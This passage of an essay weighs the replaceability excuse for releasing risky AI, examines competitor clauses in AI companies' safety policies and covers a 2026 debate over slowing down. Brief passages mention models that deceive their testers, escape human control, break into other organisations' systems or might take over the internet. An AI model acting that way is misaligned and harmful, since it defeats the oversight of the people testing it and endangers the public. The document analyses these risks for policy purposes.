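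A release can also lead rivals to release their next models sooner. Suppose it makes them bring out a stronger model three months earlier, and this model does an additional 10 units of harm a month. That adds 30 units, so holding back now prevents 58 units of harm instead of 28. Glover calls such chains spirals, and his example is a run on a currency, in which people sell because others are selling. A company that uses the replaceability argument assumes that its rivals' timetable is fixed, although its own release may affect it.

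### What if every firm makes the same calculation?

Suppose two companies release the same image generator on the same day, each certain that the other is about to. Each can truthfully say that its own release made no difference, yet the product causes harm.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the example of two men who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984), he argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if that act alone changed nothing. Shrader-Frechette (1987) criticised his approach to harms too small to notice, and argued that probabilistic risk assessment handles them better.

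Parfit later withdrew his appeal to what people do together, writing in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), that "the mistake was mine". He now thought it was enough to ask what each person had reason to believe. If neither gunman knew about the other, each is to blame for attempting murder. If they had agreed to shoot together, each did wrong by agreeing, because neither would have fired without the other's promise.

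In the remaining case, which is closest to AI, there is no agreement and each side expects the other to go ahead. Parfit asks whether changing course alone could make things worse. He pictures outcomes as a landscape, with better ones on higher ground. In a "flat valley", a person who changes course alone neither helps nor harms, but everyone would reach higher ground if they all did so. Anyone there should therefore change course if there is the slightest chance that enough others will do the same. On a "lower peak", changing course alone makes things worse, although everyone could do better by moving together.

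These pictures separate two claims in Side B's argument. A company that says restraint would achieve nothing is claiming to be in a flat valley, where it should hold back if there is any chance that others will too. A company that says restraint would make the world less safe is claiming to be on a lower peak, where holding back alone would be a mistake. The company in the example with the 28 units is in neither place, because it can improve the outcome by holding back alone.

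Parfit's landscape measures how good the outcome is for everyone, while the opening game in the section on competition measured profits. A company can lose a lot of money by being careful alone and still make the world better. So one company's restraint can be useful even if the industry is in a prisoner's dilemma.

Each company's estimate also depends on the other's. The first company's 90% is a prediction about what the second will decide, and the second may be relying on a similar prediction about the first. If each would wait when it expected the other to, the product is released only because neither trusts the other to wait. Public statements that a technology is inevitable can make this worse, because a rival that believes them will see less point in waiting. Häggström quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI saying in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", as an example of "someone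 else will" thinking in the industry.

Glover didn't think the excuse could be refuted by asking what would happen if every company reasoned like this. He drew on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the question has to describe the act fully. It then becomes "What if every company released a dangerous product that a competitor would otherwise have released?", and the answer is the same as for one company. Ignoring what others will actually do can also be disastrous. For example, a country may be destroyed if it disarms because it would be good if every country did.

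Fairness is a better basis for the complaint. If eight people are pushing a car uphill and one stops trying, the others have to push harder. Glover accepts that this is unfair, but he sees no unfairness in failing to vote when one's party will win anyway, because nobody else has to do more. According to the Pomona notes, failing to do one's share is unfair even if it doesn't burden anyone else. The dispute hardly matters for AI companies, because a company that releases a product while a rival is finishing its tests takes that rival's customers. The rival then loses business because of the other company's release as well as its own delay.

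### Does it matter who does it?

Williams's objection doesn't depend on any of these numbers. He thought utilitarianism, which judges acts by how much good or harm results, leaves out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does". A utilitarian sees no moral difference between George developing a weapon and George letting someone else develop it, provided the results are the same.

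In Williams's other example, a traveller named Jim arrives in a South American town as soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots the twentieth. Williams objects to a theory that makes the answer obvious and gives no weight to the fact that Jim would be doing the killing, though he doesn't say that Jim must refuse.

Glover replied that refusing to act just to keep one's own hands clean can be self-indulgent, because other people suffer for it. He thought we could admire the character of a man who can't bring himself to shoot and still think he made the wrong decision. This is a strong reply in Jim's case, where refusing would mean nineteen more deaths. It has little force against the company with the image generator, because holding back there prevents 28 units of harm and the company bears the cost. Keeping one's hands clean and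 protecting victims require different choices only if B3 is true.

Who did the wrong also matters to the victim. A thief who takes an unlocked bicycle from outside a busy station still has to give it back, though he may be right that someone else would have stolen it by noon. Applbaum asks what reason an adversary could give each person he harms that this person, if reasonable, would accept. A woman whose face appears in a fake picture is unlikely to accept that another company's product would have done the same to her four months later. "Invisible hands don't violate people", Applbaum writes, "people violate people", so telling her that the market did it is not much use either.

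This objection shows that replaceability has little bearing on who owes the victim compensation, but it doesn't show that a release made the world worse. A doctor who reluctantly follows a dangerous order may be less to blame than one who volunteers, because of the pressure or the doctor's motive. The availability of another doctor does very little to reduce blame.

Williams admitted that examples like his restrict the choices and leave out how the person came to face them. George can only accept or refuse the job, and he had no part in creating it. An AI company can release to a few customers, add a safeguard or warn the public, and it has usually spent months building the product that it says someone else would have released.

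### Can a careful company do more good by staying in front?

The older chemist wanted George in the laboratory partly to keep a more zealous man out. Anthropic's chief executive makes the more ambitious claim that a careful company can improve its competitors.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls wondering early in his career whether to work on AI at all. He decided that the chance of disaster depends on the choices of the people who build and govern the technology. Anthropic would therefore build AI carefully, publish safety techniques for others to use, and show that responsible practices attract good staff, and competitors would have to match it. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and stresses that it doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

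Amodei's best example is recruitment. He says that many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

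This is an upward version of one of Glover's spirals. In the extract published as *Against Utilitarianism*, Williams argues that a precedent would do little in George's case because George's situation wasn't public enough for others to follow his example. But rivals, staff and the press all watch a leading AI company, so the mechanism is plausible there. It also works against the replaceability argument, because a company whose example changes the industry can't also say that its choices make no difference.

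The evidence that it has worked is mixed. The recruitment story comes from a chief executive describing his own success, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies. In a December 2026 commentary on the essay, Zvi Mowshowitz says he likes the method but worries that rivals may overestimate how much recruits care, because people who want to work at Anthropic have a reason to praise what the company is proud of. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

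Customers may reward a firm for taking a stand. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported in March that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts in the days after it stood up to the Pentagon. But a few days of downloads after a widely publicized dispute don't show that customers will reward safety testing, which gets much less attention.

Rivals have also adopted similar policies. Anthropic published its framework for testing models for dangerous abilities in September 2023, OpenAI published one in December 2023 and Google followed in May 2024. This order is consistent with the other two following Anthropic's example, but Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, points out that pressure from regulators on all three companies could also explain it. Companies that hear the same warnings from the same governments will often produce similar documents,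 and one will publish first even if it doesn't influence the others.

A more recent case is the embedded evaluator, an outside inspector who works inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Mowshowitz says OpenAI then did the same. But the White House Accord also encouraged such inspections, so Anthropic may not deserve all the credit. Mowshowitz adds that the companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. If so, the practice that spread was useful but weaker than the one they announced.

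The example could be too weak even if every company followed it. Mowshowitz thinks the "top" to which Anthropic is racing is still "woefully inadequate". Häggström (2025) gives reasons to worry about the testing frameworks in particular. No amount of testing can cover every situation a model will meet, and a model capable of deceiving its testers may pass. Companies also have to run a model internally to test it, which is itself risky if the model is dangerous enough. Imperfect tests are still better than none for ordinary harms, but for the most dangerous models, a standard that every company meets could leave everyone feeling safer than they are.

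The most serious difficulty, which Amodei concedes, is that the leader has the most influence on its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. Suppose that without a careful company, the industry would release the image generator in month 8, and it would do 5 units of harm a month until the filter arrives in month 20, for a total of 60. If a careful company joins, its competition brings the release forward to month 4, but its example makes every company's version 20% less harmful. The product now does 4 units a month for 16 months, or 64 in all, which is slightly worse. A 30% improvement would bring the total down to 56, and so would a filter that arrived two months sooner because of the company's research. The race to the top can therefore reduce or increase total harm, depending on how much longer it leaves the product on the market without a filter.

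Mowshowitz thinks the trade is a bad one because Anthropic encourages other firms to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as well as to improve their safety practices. He also points to a footnote in which Amodei says that a company can still influence others for the better without being in the lead, though less strongly. If so, a careful company's good influence is a reason to be near the front, but Anthropic needs another argument for being in the lead.

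Critics can also point to the industry's history. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. Each later company founded out of distrust of an earlier one also had a reason for entering the industry that would have sounded responsible to its founders. But each was also another company that the others could cite as a reason to hurry.

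Each additional rival strengthens the replaceability argument. Suppose every rival independently has an even chance of releasing the image generator four months after the first company could. With one rival, holding back prevents 60 units of harm. With two, there is a 75% chance that at least one releases, so holding back prevents 40, and with three it prevents 30. A company that enters the market because "someone else will build it anyway" makes that more likely to be true for every other company. Entering may still have been right if it made the others careful enough to compensate. Nobody can observe how the past decade would have gone without Anthropic, so nobody can test whether its entry had that effect.

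The companies could also have supported laws to limit the race. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that AI companies had spent years stalling meaningful regulation, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place", he said. Amodei would reply that Anthropic has long called for mandatory risk assessments, and his essay proposes laws that go further, including speed limits. That makes Tegmark's charge less fair to Anthropic than to companies that opposed such laws, but Anthropic still had to decide how fast to move before such laws existed.

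### How could anyone tell sincere reasoning from self-serving reasoning?

A company that is sincerely worried about careless rivals and a company that wants those rivals' customers may give the same reasons for the same release. Telling them apart requires looking for situations in which they would behave differently.

Cases where a company has a big lead are the most useful for testing whether competition is its real reason for releasing. In the table above, holding back prevents 14.5 units of harm when the rival is one month behind and 55 when it is ten months behind. A company that believes the replaceability argument should be much more willing to wait when its lead is long. If it releases just as quickly either way, and cites rivals when they are close and customer benefits when they aren't, competition probably isn't its real reason.

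Evidence of sacrifice can help too. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that it sometimes had less choice than it appeared to. The race to the top makes these episodes harder to interpret, because if responsible conduct attracts staff and customers, as Amodei claims, a purely selfish company would copy much of it. Only choices that the company expected to cost more than they brought in can show that it cares about anything besides its own interests.

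Before each release, the company could also write down which rival it fears, how likely that rival is to release a similar product, and how soon. When it gives a 90% chance of a similar product within four months, it should be right about nine times in ten. But if a rival launches four months after the company does, that doesn't show the rival would have launched by then if the company had waited, since the company's release may have hurried it. The company can only learn that by sometimes holding back. If it always releases first, it will never collect the evidence its excuse depends on, and it shouldn't count the lack of that evidence in its favour.

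Finally, it matters whether the company can say what would change its mind. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. Mowshowitz says Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to notice this in time, or to stop if he does. A company could answer this objection by naming in advance the test result that would make it stop, and promising to keep to that limit whatever its rivals did. Anthropic had a commitment much like this until February 2026.

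## May a firm lower its safeguards because a rival has lower ones?

The commitment that Anthropic gave up in February 2026 was part of its safety policy. Companies use these policies to set out which dangerous abilities they will test their models for, and which safeguards they will add if they find those abilities. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025). At least six of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, refer explicitly or implicitly to rivals' models. Some policies contain a competitor clause, which lets the company change its safeguards in response to what rivals do, and so in effect makes the replaceability argument part of the company's own rules.

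### Compared with what?

Competitor clauses rely on marginal risk, which is the risk a product adds to a chosen baseline, rather than absolute risk, which is the total. Williams and colleagues think companies are generally right to look at marginal risk, because it is easier to estimate and shows how much difference a model makes. But the size of the marginal risk depends on the baseline.

Suppose a company's new model could help a beginner make poison gas. If the company releases it without safeguards, the chance of a mass poisoning in the next year will be 3.2%. The table uses invented numbers to compare this risk with four baselines.

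| Baseline | Chance of an attack in that world | Risk added, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No AI models | 1.0% | 2.2 |
| The models available in 2023 | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| The market when the company released its previous model | 1.6% | 1.6 |
| Today's market, including a rival's unguarded model | 3.0% | 0.2 |

The company can truthfully say that its release adds only 0.2 points, and a critic would be right that AI has more than tripled the danger. The last row is the one to use for predicting what this release will change, while the first is better for deciding whether the public should accept what the industry is doing. A company that looks only at the last row never has to consider the other two points, and neither does the next company to release a similar model.

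Other industries use marginal risk too, but seldom to justify lowering safeguards because a rival has lower ones. A principle in European transport regulation requires new systems to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, which holds newcomers to a good standard. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The nearest parallel they found is virus research. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add little risk. But those laboratories work under strict outside supervision, while AI companies mostly judge the risks themselves.

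### How did rivals get into the policies?

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. Its example was a "clearly bad actor" scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI itself would help to stop it.

The October 2024 version was broader, and the clause was still there in May 2025. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. This version dropped the earlier requirements that the rival be malicious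 and about to cause a catastrophe, and that Anthropic consult others before acting.

OpenAI's first policy, in December 2023, had no clause about competitors. In April 2025 OpenAI added a section headed "Marginal risk" to its *Preparedness Framework*, saying it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists four conditions for doing so. OpenAI would rigorously confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause soon drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The April version was still OpenAI's latest when Williams and colleagues compared the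 policies that October.

Google DeepMind moved in the other direction. Its first policy, in May 2024, did not mention rivals' safeguards. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that line in September 2025, but kept a narrower provision that it might relax its security against theft for a model whose abilities were not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker protection. This is easier to defend than the February wording, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally capable one is freely available. The company still maintained that some of its safeguards would do little for society unless the whole field adopted them.

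Meta's policy of February 2025 goes furthest in one respect, because it treats a model as posing a critical risk only if the catastrophe in question "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this means that if two companies each had a model that could help a terrorist build the same weapon, neither model would be critical. By the same reasoning, neither of Parfit's two gunmen would be responsible for the killing, since the victim would have died without his shot. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies this test.

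### What did Anthropic change in 2026?

Anthropic dropped its promise to hold models back until safeguards made their risks acceptable in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone. For example, protection against theft of its models by well-equipped states moved from its plans to its recommendations.

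Anthropic (2026) gave the collective action problem as its main reason for the change. It also said that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which left it with a weak case for action by other companies and governments. It added that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards needed for more powerful models. On this last point, it cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

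These difficulties are real, but not all of them are reasons to carry on. Under its old policy, Anthropic had to stop if it couldn't build a safeguard the policy required. Instead, it treated the impossibility as a reason to change the policy.

Appendix A of the new policy replaces the old competitor clause with three conditional commitments. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research.

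| Situation | What Anthropic commits to | Will it delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes |
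| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, and neither covers a careless competitor close behind. Anthropic fears that case most, and it is probably the most common kind of race. A single rival with weak safeguards releases Anthropic from the second commitment, however careful the others are.

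The burden of proof has also moved. OpenAI's 2025 clause requires the company to confirm that a rival is careless before lowering its own safeguards, so the safeguards stay if it can't tell. Under Anthropic's Appendix A, the stricter standard applies only when the company has strong evidence about its rivals, and without that evidence it has promised nothing further. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

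Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Since April, Anthropic has said in Appendix A that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, to make its models safer. It described this as a clarification, and the statement is one of intent, which leaves the choice with the company. In November Anthropic did postpone training its next model, but Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay was not a response to any incident. In the July version, Anthropic still concedes that the situation it changed the policy to prepare for "has not yet arisen".

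One of the conditions in Appendix A has come closer to being met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had reached its threshold for automated research. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not reached the threshold. If a highly capable model is now imminent, the first commitment depends on whether Anthropic has clear evidence of a lead, and Anthropic itself judges whether it does. The company said it was still working out the implications.

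### Can a firm know that weaker safeguards will do no harm?

Anthropic and OpenAI justified their 2025 clauses by saying that relaxing their own safeguards would add little or nothing to the total risk if a rival's model was already dangerous. Williams and colleagues divide this claim into three steps and think a company would find each very hard to establish.

A company must first show that the rival's model has the dangerous ability. This is hard to do even for a company's own models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. To judge a rival's model, a company may have to rely on press releases and published test scores, which can be incomplete or exaggerated. If it overrates the rival's model, it will relax its own safeguards in response to a danger that doesn't exist.

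A dispute in 2026 shows that even full access to a company's data can settle little. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's private data on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, and most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. Anthropic has also told investors that it once noticed a significant acceleration in its own development only afterwards.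 A competitor would have to judge Anthropic's acceleration from outside, with almost none of this data.

The company must then show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Rivals keep some safeguards secret, and using the model doesn't reveal all of them. Companies can also get equally good results by different methods, so a missing filter doesn't prove that a model is unprotected. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, which makes a fair comparison unlikely.

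Finally, the company must show that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully raise the total risk. For deliberate misuse, a second unsafe model may sometimes add little risk, because a terrorist needs only one that will help. But Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if the terrorist knows about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing by using the two together. A terrorist may try a famous model first and never have heard of an obscure one that would help. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than alone.

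The claim is weaker still for models that might escape human control, because a second company's model adds to the risk from the first. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%. Williams and colleagues also worry that escaped models might make each other more dangerous.

If a company is 80% likely to be right at each step and its errors are independent, it has about a 51% chance of being right at all three. The errors probably aren't independent, since a company that wants to launch has a reason to overrate its rival's model and underrate its rival's safeguards. Williams and colleagues warn that competitive pressure could strengthen biases of this kind. So the pressure a company cites to justify relaxing its safeguards is also a reason to distrust its assessment.

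### Does a rival's carelessness protect anyone?

The excuse that a rival has lower safeguards fails almost completely for accidents, because the harm grows with the number of people who use an unsafe product. As a hypothetical example, suppose two chatbots have 50 million users each. In a year, a chatbot with good safeguards gives advice that seriously harms one user in 100,000, and a chatbot without them harms five in 100,000. If only the rival has dropped its safeguards, 2,500 of its users and 500 of the first company's are harmed, a total of 3,000. If the first company drops its safeguards as well, the total rises to 5,000. The additional 2,000 victims are the first company's own customers, and its safeguards would have protected them whatever the rival did.

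The first company might reply that cautious chatbots refuse too many questions, so its users will leave for the rival and come to harm there. If it kept its safeguards and lost 10 million users to the rival, the total would be 3,400, compared with 5,000 if it dropped them. Even if it lost every user, the total would only reach 5,000. In this example, keeping the safeguards could raise the total only if the rival's chatbot were more dangerous than the first company's would be without them.

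Competitor clauses are mostly about catastrophic misuse, and no company in the GovAI brief cites its rivals to justify relaxing its safeguards against bad medical advice. But a safeguard against one danger often helps with others, and a company that gets used to comparing itself with the worst firm in the market may start doing so for other risks. Williams and colleagues name mental health crises, help with suicide attempts and bad health advice as risks that would grow if a second company relaxed its safeguards.

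### How do standards erode?

Standards could decline even if companies made these assessments perfectly. Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which this might happen.

In the first, a single company sets off a sudden fall in safeguards. Suppose five companies have similar safeguards and one drops its own. Each of the other four can then say that a rival is less careful, and each would lose customers by being the last to respond. The least responsible company has in effect set the standard for the others, though it had no authority to do so and may not have intended to.

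In the second, safeguards weaken gradually. Suppose each new release raises the total risk by 5% compared with the models already on the market, and each company thinks that is acceptable. After ten releases, the total risk is 63% higher, though nobody approved an increase of more than 5%. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of this as "risk creep".

A fixed baseline would make this gradual decline visible, because the tenth release would be compared with the models of 2023 and everyone could see the total increase in danger. Anthropic does something like this in one part of its policy. To decide whether a model would give a team the expertise needed for new chemical or biological weapons, the July version suggests comparing it with a world that had only the best models of 2023. On that test, a rival's reckless release can't make Anthropic's model look less dangerous. But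 a company that measures a danger against a fixed baseline can still cite its rivals when it decides how to respond to that danger.

### What can be said for competitor clauses?

A filter that blocks questions about poison gas will sometimes refuse to answer a chemistry teacher or a pest controller. If every would-be poisoner could quickly get the blocked information from a rival, the filter would inconvenience honest people without protecting anyone. The company could put the money it spends on the filter to better use. Williams and colleagues accept that scaling back in such cases seems reasonable at first sight.

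This argument is sound when the safeguard changes nothing, but even a small effect can matter a lot when the possible harm is large. In the example at the start of this section, the company's unguarded model added 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a mass poisoning. If such an attack would kill 1,000 people, that is two expected deaths a year. Many people would accept a safeguard that irritates some chemistry teachers to prevent those deaths.

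A firm may also have a duty to adopt a safeguard that wouldn't change the outcome. Williams and colleagues compare AI companies with the owners of five asbestos mines. A worker got cancer after working at all five, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each owner can truthfully say that protecting him at its own mine would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable.

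Another defence is that the companies disclosed their conditions in advance. A company that publishes a competitor clause and later uses it hasn't broken its word, and anyone who dislikes the clause can complain before it matters. This answers a charge of deceit, provided people understood the clause. Anthropic put its escape clause in a footnote, and according to Williams and Freund, many people thought the pause commitment was binding and Anthropic failed to correct them. Disclosure also isn't the same as consent, because customers who read the policy can go elsewhere but the victims of a poison gas attack have no such choice. A company that has recognised a danger in writing and then weakened its protection will also find it hard to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

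A more ambitious defence is that conditional promises can discourage carelessness. In the first game in the section on competition, a company that goes fast while its rival is careful earns 8, and two careful companies earn 6 each. If the rival stays careful whatever happens, the fast company earns 8 in every round. But if the rival matches it from the second round on, the fast company earns 8 and then 3, a total of 11 instead of the 12 it would have earned by staying careful, and it falls further behind in each later round. A company that promises to be careful as long as its rivals are may therefore do more to keep them careful than one that promises to be careful whatever they do.

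None of the policies defends its clause in quite this way, but the logic is reasonable. Its weakness is that carrying out the threat makes another product less safe, which harms the public as well as the rival, whereas a fine hurts only the company that went fast. The threat also works only on a rival that can see what others are doing and cares about future rounds. A reckless company that expects to win soon will ignore it.

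OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival is the best feature of any of these clauses. Suppose two companies make this promise and measure safeguards accurately. If one relaxes its safeguards in response to a third company, it will still be more protective than the third. If the other then relaxes its own in response to the first, it must remain more protective than the first. Neither can therefore cause the other to fall below the third company's level.

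But the protection this promise requires depends on how bad the worst rival is. In the chatbot example, a company that weakened its safeguards until it harmed four users in 100,000 could say it was more protective than a rival that harmed five. Total victims would still rise from 3,000 to 4,500. Keeping its safeguards would have led to less harm overall unless the company lost more than 37.5 million of its 50 million users to the rival. The promise also relies on accurate comparisons. Two companies that each overrate their own safeguards could both sincerely believe they were the more careful one, and take turns relaxing them. OpenAI's condition that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk should rule out many of these cases, but OpenAI decides what counts as meaningful.

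### Was Anthropic's new policy better or worse?

Williams and Freund, who co-wrote the October brief, reviewed version 3.0 soon after it appeared. They were rather negative at first but became more positive as they studied it.

They worried most about the loss of the promise to pause, which they thought made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Such a promise draws attention if a company breaks it and shows the world that the danger is serious if the company keeps it. A report in which the company admits a high risk and justifies the release anyway would not have the same effect. But Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they point out that the old escape clause made all its commitments conditional in principle.

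They also describe a change in the starting point. The old policy began with strong safeguards for future models, which Anthropic could lower if its rivals weren't adopting similar ones. The new one begins with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The two policies could in principle lead to the same result, but the starting point matters a great deal because it applies whenever a company has too little information to know which situation it is in, which is often.

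Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing its most capable models.

Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. It also began publishing regular Risk Reports, which cover some models it uses only internally and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it relies partly on marginal risk when it judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and say what it has done to encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust that helps govern the company must both approve. These rules make it harder to use competition casually as an excuse, because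 Anthropic must put its reasoning in writing while it is still making the decision.

Williams and Freund compared three options for Anthropic. It could have kept its promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise openly, which they thought preferable. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had passed a threshold, since doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

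This is a good argument for honesty about the policy, but it doesn't show that the policy was unworkable. If a homeowner keeps quiet about a cracked chimney because repairs are expensive, it would make more sense to send an inspector than to abolish the duty to repair it. Williams and Freund themselves complain that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports, and that independent review is required only in narrow circumstances.

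Anthropic has since accepted more outside scrutiny. In April it gave the trust the power to request an external review and approve the reviewers, and since July it has had to disclose every redaction in the public version of a Risk Report. In July it also relaxed the requirement to share completely unredacted reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic explained that some of the information was highly sensitive and the company was growing, but the change means fewer insiders can spot a misleading omission.

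In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic reports that it met one of its new safety goals in October, almost three months ahead of schedule, when it finished building an internal system for finding ways around its safeguards. The system was meant to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's public bug bounty programme combined. The goal was measurable and had a deadline, so it was more demanding than a vague promise to improve, although Anthropic assessed the result itself.

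METR's review is better evidence that the new arrangements can produce public disagreement. Anthropic shared private data with METR, and METR then published its doubts about the threshold. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review. According to Zinner, the material METR could not publish included forecasts for future models, which Anthropic partly relied on when it declared the threshold met five days later.

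## Could a leading firm slow down on its own?

Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay a model only if it has a significant lead or if its most advanced rivals are all careful too. When companies say they can't slow down alone, they could mean that slowing down would ruin them, or that their rivals would carry on and the industry would move as fast as before. A company might easily survive a pause that didn't slow anyone else. The second half of 2026 is a good test of both claims, because the heads of the leading companies said publicly that AI was moving too fast and then had to decide what to do about it.

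### Who asked for a slowdown?

On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from enormous amounts of data. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he wrote on X, "Neither company is acting responsibly," and accused both of "gambling with our lives".

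In a statement that appears at length in Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon also tried to explain why people who feared the technology kept building it. Many people at OpenAI, he wrote, had not really taken in the danger. People at Anthropic had, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. This is the worried firm's argument, and Coxon, who had worked among the people who make it, didn't accept it. He thought that anyone who accepts the race needs extraordinary confidence that there is no better course, and that a private company shouldn't take such a gamble.

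This employee's account of what his colleagues believe matches the reasoning in Anthropic's policy, which makes it stronger evidence than one employee's account usually is. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

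Four days after the resignation, Amodei called for a slowdown himself. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation. The second was that in July, AI models OpenAI was testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of models could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

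He had thought that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now he believed that even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
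3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, letting in outside evaluators. The commitment was worth making because nobody could check a promise to slow down without something like these evaluators. But a company can let them in without slowing down.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported the essay, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

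### Did they need anyone's permission?

David Sacks replied to Amodei and Altman on 13 September, telling them to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them (Townhall, 2026). He wrote that their two companies "have a duopoly on frontier intelligence" by market share, revenue growth and model capability, and that they had claimed their lead was widening. He said he would support them if they slowed down.

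He told them to stop pretending that they needed the government to suspend antitrust law, which restricts collusion between rivals, so they could "form a cartel". He also told them to stop asking for a regulatory approval process that would override product liability law, which can make companies pay for harm their products cause. He objected to using METR to police competitors who weren't at the frontier, and said that it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the company's research threshold in the autumn, which is slight evidence against that last charge.

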